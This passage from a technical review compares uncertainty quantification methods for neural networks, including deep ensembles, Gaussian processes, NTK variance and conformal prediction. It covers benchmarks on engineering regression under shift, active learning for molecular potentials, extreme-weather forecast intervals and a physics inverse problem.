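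*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) repeated the test on five datasets, and single networks and variational inference again failed on the naval dataset. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead divides the rows into two clusters and trains on the more spread-out one, which shifts all the inputs together. The 2019 comparison did not include deep ensembles, so it does not show how they would handle the gaps.

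### Regression under increasing shift

The case for ensembles under distribution shift rests largely on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019). *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites it among the benchmarks that made ensembles the standard method, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers, so their results do not directly apply to regression. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson (2023) assembled eight image-based regression datasets with realistic shifts and found important limitations in the common methods.

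On tabular data, the ranking of methods depends on the metric. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), a deep ensemble had the best NLL under shift, closely followed by BatchEnsemble, a variant that uses fewer resources by sharing weights. But on one of the two datasets, a single network had the best calibration both with and without the shift. The paper attributes the ensembles' higher calibration error on in-distribution data to the epistemic uncertainty they add. This is consistent with the earlier finding that well-calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble.

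The most systematic regression test comes from Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared twelve methods on seven engineering datasets, each with a physically meaningful variable along which conditions can change, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship. Each dataset has three splits:

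- **Random.** Training and test rows come from the same distribution.
- **Soft shift.** The test rows lean towards one end of the variable but still overlap with the training rows. A row one standard deviation below the average has an 82% chance of being available for training, compared with 18% for a row one standard deviation above it.
- **Hard shift.** On five datasets the test range lies wholly outside the training range. The other two test a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's move from autumn into winter.

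All the methods aimed for intervals that cover 95% of targets. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always give an interval. No method ranked consistently above the others, although seven datasets are too few to rule out moderate differences.

The methods failed in different ways. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing beyond the training range. Some GPs reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the range of the targets. Ensembles ranked the errors correctly but underestimated their size.

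Improvements on validation data from the training conditions predicted improvements on random and softly shifted test data, but not under hard shift, where the rank correlation was 0.04. Using validation data to choose a GP kernel changed coverage under hard shift by up to 47 percentage points, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Methods such as NUQLS may have the same problem, because their overall scale comes from validation data.

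The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, can return an infinite interval, which amounts to giving no answer. It weights each calibration example by the density of its inputs in use divided by their density in training. The new case also gets a weight, and if that exceeds 5% of the total, the 95% interval becomes infinite. Coverage stayed close to the target on cases with finite intervals, but under hard shift an average of 85% of cases got infinite ones. Using the exact density ratios did not reduce this share, because too few calibration examples resembled the new cases. An infinite interval is a legitimate warning, but the finite intervals were not always reliable, and on the concrete dataset only 67% of the few finite intervals contained the target.

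In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six classification methods on synthetic data. All six were well calibrated on familiar data, but none of the four based on deep learning, which included an ensemble and MC dropout, consistently became more uncertain away from the training data.

### Why decision tasks reward the right order

Active learning uses a model to select the examples that an expert or a computationally intensive calculation should label next. The usual rule is to select the candidates with the highest uncertainty, and multiplying every uncertainty by the same positive number doesn't change which candidates those are. An ensemble that ranks errors correctly but understates them could therefore still be excellent at active learning, even though it would fail a coverage test.

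Suppose the errors for three candidates have true standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4. One method predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Its intervals are ten times too narrow, but its uncertainties still lead to the right choice of candidate. Another method predicts 2.65 for all three. This matches the overall root-mean-square error, so rescaling would not help, and identical uncertainties give no basis for choosing between the candidates.

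Decisions based on a threshold also depend on the absolute size of the standard deviation, as do the safety margins discussed earlier. If a system asks for help whenever the standard deviation exceeds 3, it never asks when it uses the method that gives 0.4. The wheel bandit is an intermediate case, because the size of the spread in sampled rewards matters relative to the differences between the actions' average rewards.

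Studies often test whether cases with higher stated uncertainty have larger errors by computing the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, which compares only their rank order. Even perfect uncertainties would not reach a correlation of 1, because each error is a single random draw, so a case with a wide error distribution can still have a small error by chance.

### Choosing training data for molecular simulation

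A neural network potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the derivatives of the energy with respect to the atoms' positions give the forces. Each training example requires a long quantum-mechanical calculation, so active learning can save a lot of computation.

Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, use the empirical NTK variance of one trained network, with the gradient of the predicted energy as the features. A random projection shortens each gradient to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Because a GP's variance does not depend on the targets once the kernel is fixed, the program can update it after each choice, before anyone has calculated the new energy:

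$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = U(x) - \frac{C(x,x')^2}{\lambda + U(x')} .$$

Here $x'$ is the arrangement just chosen, $U$ is the variance, $C$ is the posterior covariance between the predictions at $x$ and $x'$, and $\lambda$ serves as the noise variance.

Suppose two almost identical arrangements each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.95 between them, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. After the program chooses one, the other's variance falls to 0.18. A third arrangement, with a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.1 with the chosen one, keeps almost all of its variance, so the program chooses it next. Without the update, the program would have chosen both of the almost identical arrangements.

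The baselines included a three-member ensemble, MC dropout, SWAG and evidential learning, in which a single network also outputs the parameters of a distribution over its prediction. The table shows how well the uncertainties matched force errors on held-out arrangements of small molecules. The retention score measures the error that remains as one discards the most uncertain predictions, scaled so that discarding in the ideal order scores 0 and discarding in a random order scores 1.

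| Method | Rank correlation with error | Retention score | Calibration error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.015 |
| SWAG | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.048 |
| MC dropout | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.011 |
| Evidential | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.024 |

Dropout had the lowest calibration error but was one of the worst methods at ranking errors, so anyone choosing a method for active learning by calibration alone would have picked the wrong one. The NTK and the ensemble ranked errors about equally well.

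In active learning, the NTK method clearly outperformed the ensemble. On Transition-1X, a dataset of chemical reactions, it reached a force error of about 4 kilocalories per mole per ångström with 450 labelled arrangements, while the ensemble needed nearly 1,000. With 1,000 arrangements, the NTK method's error was about 1.2. One cycle of selection and training took 2,423 seconds for the NTK method and 6,225 for the ensemble.

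Most of that lead came from avoiding near-duplicates. When Ananth and Yue switched off the updates within each batch of 50, the NTK method's error rose from 1.2 to about 3, closer to the ensemble's 4. They did not test an ensemble that also avoided duplicates, and they acknowledge that the comparison leaves out methods designed to select diverse examples. The ensemble also had only three members. A variance estimated from three Gaussian values has a relative error of 100%, although combining the forces on many atoms reduces this.

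Ensembles have been hard to beat in this field. Tan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles. In the table above, three of the four single-network methods ranked errors much worse than an ensemble of only three networks. The NTK is a promising exception, but the evidence so far covers isolated molecules and comes from one group.

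### Intervals for extreme weather

Training several copies of a large weather model is too expensive for most users. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez, 2026) instead adds prediction intervals to four existing AI models: FourCastNetV2, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS. The study ran no ensembles, and its baseline was split conformal prediction with one interval width per weather variable.

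Despite the title, the kernel uses only features from the last layer, so the method is a form of Bayesian last layer. The data came from 100 dates in 2021, each three days before a flood, storm or other disaster. After computing the GP variance, Miñoza and colleagues multiplied the standard deviations by whatever factor gave 90% coverage. Almost any uncertainty estimate would reach about 90% coverage after this step, so the resulting 89% to 91% for surface temperature is weak evidence about the kernel.

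They report that their intervals were 31% to 37% narrower than the conformal ones in representative cases. For FourCastNetV2's forecasts of sea-level pressure one day ahead, the stated widths were 140 pascals for their intervals, with 89% coverage, and 211 pascals for the conformal ones, with 90% coverage. This advantage is hard to explain, because the version that gave the narrow intervals assigned almost the same width to every date, at least at the six-hour lead time for which the paper gives the variation. A constant interval that covers 90% of errors should be about as wide as the conformal one. The difference may come from how the study tested or reported the widths. For example, a 90% half-width is 1.64 times the standard deviation for Gaussian errors, so comparing a standard deviation with a 90% half-width would produce a gap of about this size.

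A second version of the method, which reduces the features to statistically independent components, gave interval widths that varied more between dates. But wider intervals did not reliably go with larger errors. For AIFS, the rank correlation between width and error for temperature at 850 hectopascals was 0.33 at six hours, 0.08 at 48 hours and 0.32 at 120 hours. With 100 dates, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero, and the number of components was chosen to maximise this correlation. For Pangu-Weather, the correlation was 0.56 at six hours and zero from 12 to 72 hours.

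Ranking was the kernel's strength in the molecular study but was weak in the weather study, where the coverage came from rescaling. This may be because the weather method reduces a global forecast to a few averages and other statistics from the last layer, while AdaptNTK uses gradients with respect to all the weights. However, the tasks differ too much for the two studies to show whether this is the reason.

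### A physics problem with a known answer

Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, simulated data from a known curve so they could check the error bars against the truth. The curve is the difference between the momentum distributions of up and down quarks in the proton, as a function of the fraction $x$ of the proton's momentum that a quark carries. The 248 simulated measurements have realistic, correlated errors. Each measurement depends on a weighted average of the curve, and together they constrain the curve only for $x$ between about 0.07 and 0.75.

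They compared GPs, ensembles of 100 networks, and the empirical NTK of a single network. To judge the error bars in the range of the data, they divided the deviation from the truth by the stated uncertainty. With $d$ the vector of deviations at the measured points and $C$ the stated covariance matrix,

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\,d^{\top}C^{+}d} ,$$

where $C^{+}$ inverts $C$ along its $n$ most variable directions and ignores the rest. A value near 1 is ideal, and a value well above 1 means overconfidence. The last column gives the range in which $R$ should fall 95% of the time if the uncertainty is right.

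| Method | $R$ | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| GP, squared exponential kernel | 1.08 | 0.35–1.67 |
| Ensemble, all trained on the same noisy data | 2.84 | 0.59–1.41 |
| Ensemble, new noise added for each network | 0.74 | 0.49–1.51 |
| NTK at the random starting weights | 9.51 | 0.35–1.67 |
| NTK at the trained weights | 0.67 | 0.68–1.31 |

The ordinary ensemble was overconfident because all its members fitted the same noise, and giving each network its own noisy copy of the data fixed this. The NTK worked only after training, when the kernel reflected what the network had learned. These results come from one simulated dataset and the expected ranges are wide, so the evidence is enough to identify the two large failures but not to rank the other three methods.

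The ranking of the methods changed outside the range of the data. The GP had given one of the closest reconstructions of the curve, but its error band shrank to nothing as $x$ approached zero and did not contain the truth. This happened because Elmer and colleagues built a factor $x^{\alpha}(1-x)^{\beta}$ into the models to make the curve behave sensibly at both ends, and the factor also forces the GP's standard deviation to zero there. The band from the ensemble with new noise for each network grew most at small $x$ and covered the truth. The trained NTK gave a narrower band. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 barely affected the fit to the data but substantially changed the ensembles' predictions and error bands below $x = 0.07$, so the bands in that region mostly reflect the assumed value of $\alpha$.

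A further test used each reconstructed curve in predictions for another experiment, which included some measurements at smaller $x$. Only the untrained NTK clearly failed, but the test was easy to pass because the curve contributes little to those measurements.

### Which methods held up in which tests

| Test | Held up best | Failed | Ensembles included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap splits, NLL | Linearised Laplace, relative to the others | Single network, mean-field | No |
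| Hard shift in engineering, coverage | None that always gave an interval | All eleven that did | Yes |
| Hard shift in engineering, ranking | Ensembles | Not clear | Yes |
| Molecules, ranking | NTK and ensemble | Dropout, SWAG, evidential | Yes, three members |
| Weather, ranking | None consistently | Last-layer kernel at most lead times | No |
| Physics, within the data | GP, trained NTK, ensemble with new noise | Untrained NTK, ordinary ensemble | Yes, 100 members |
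| Physics, outside the data | Ensemble with new noise | GP with the built-in factor | Yes, 100 members |

Ensembles and the full NTK of a trained network have the best support for choosing what to label next, and the NTK takes less computation. None of these methods has been shown to give reliable intervals outside the training range without data from the new conditions. No study here tested linearised Laplace or NUQLS against a well-tuned ensemble on the gap splits, which would be the most relevant comparison for choosing a method for these intervals.
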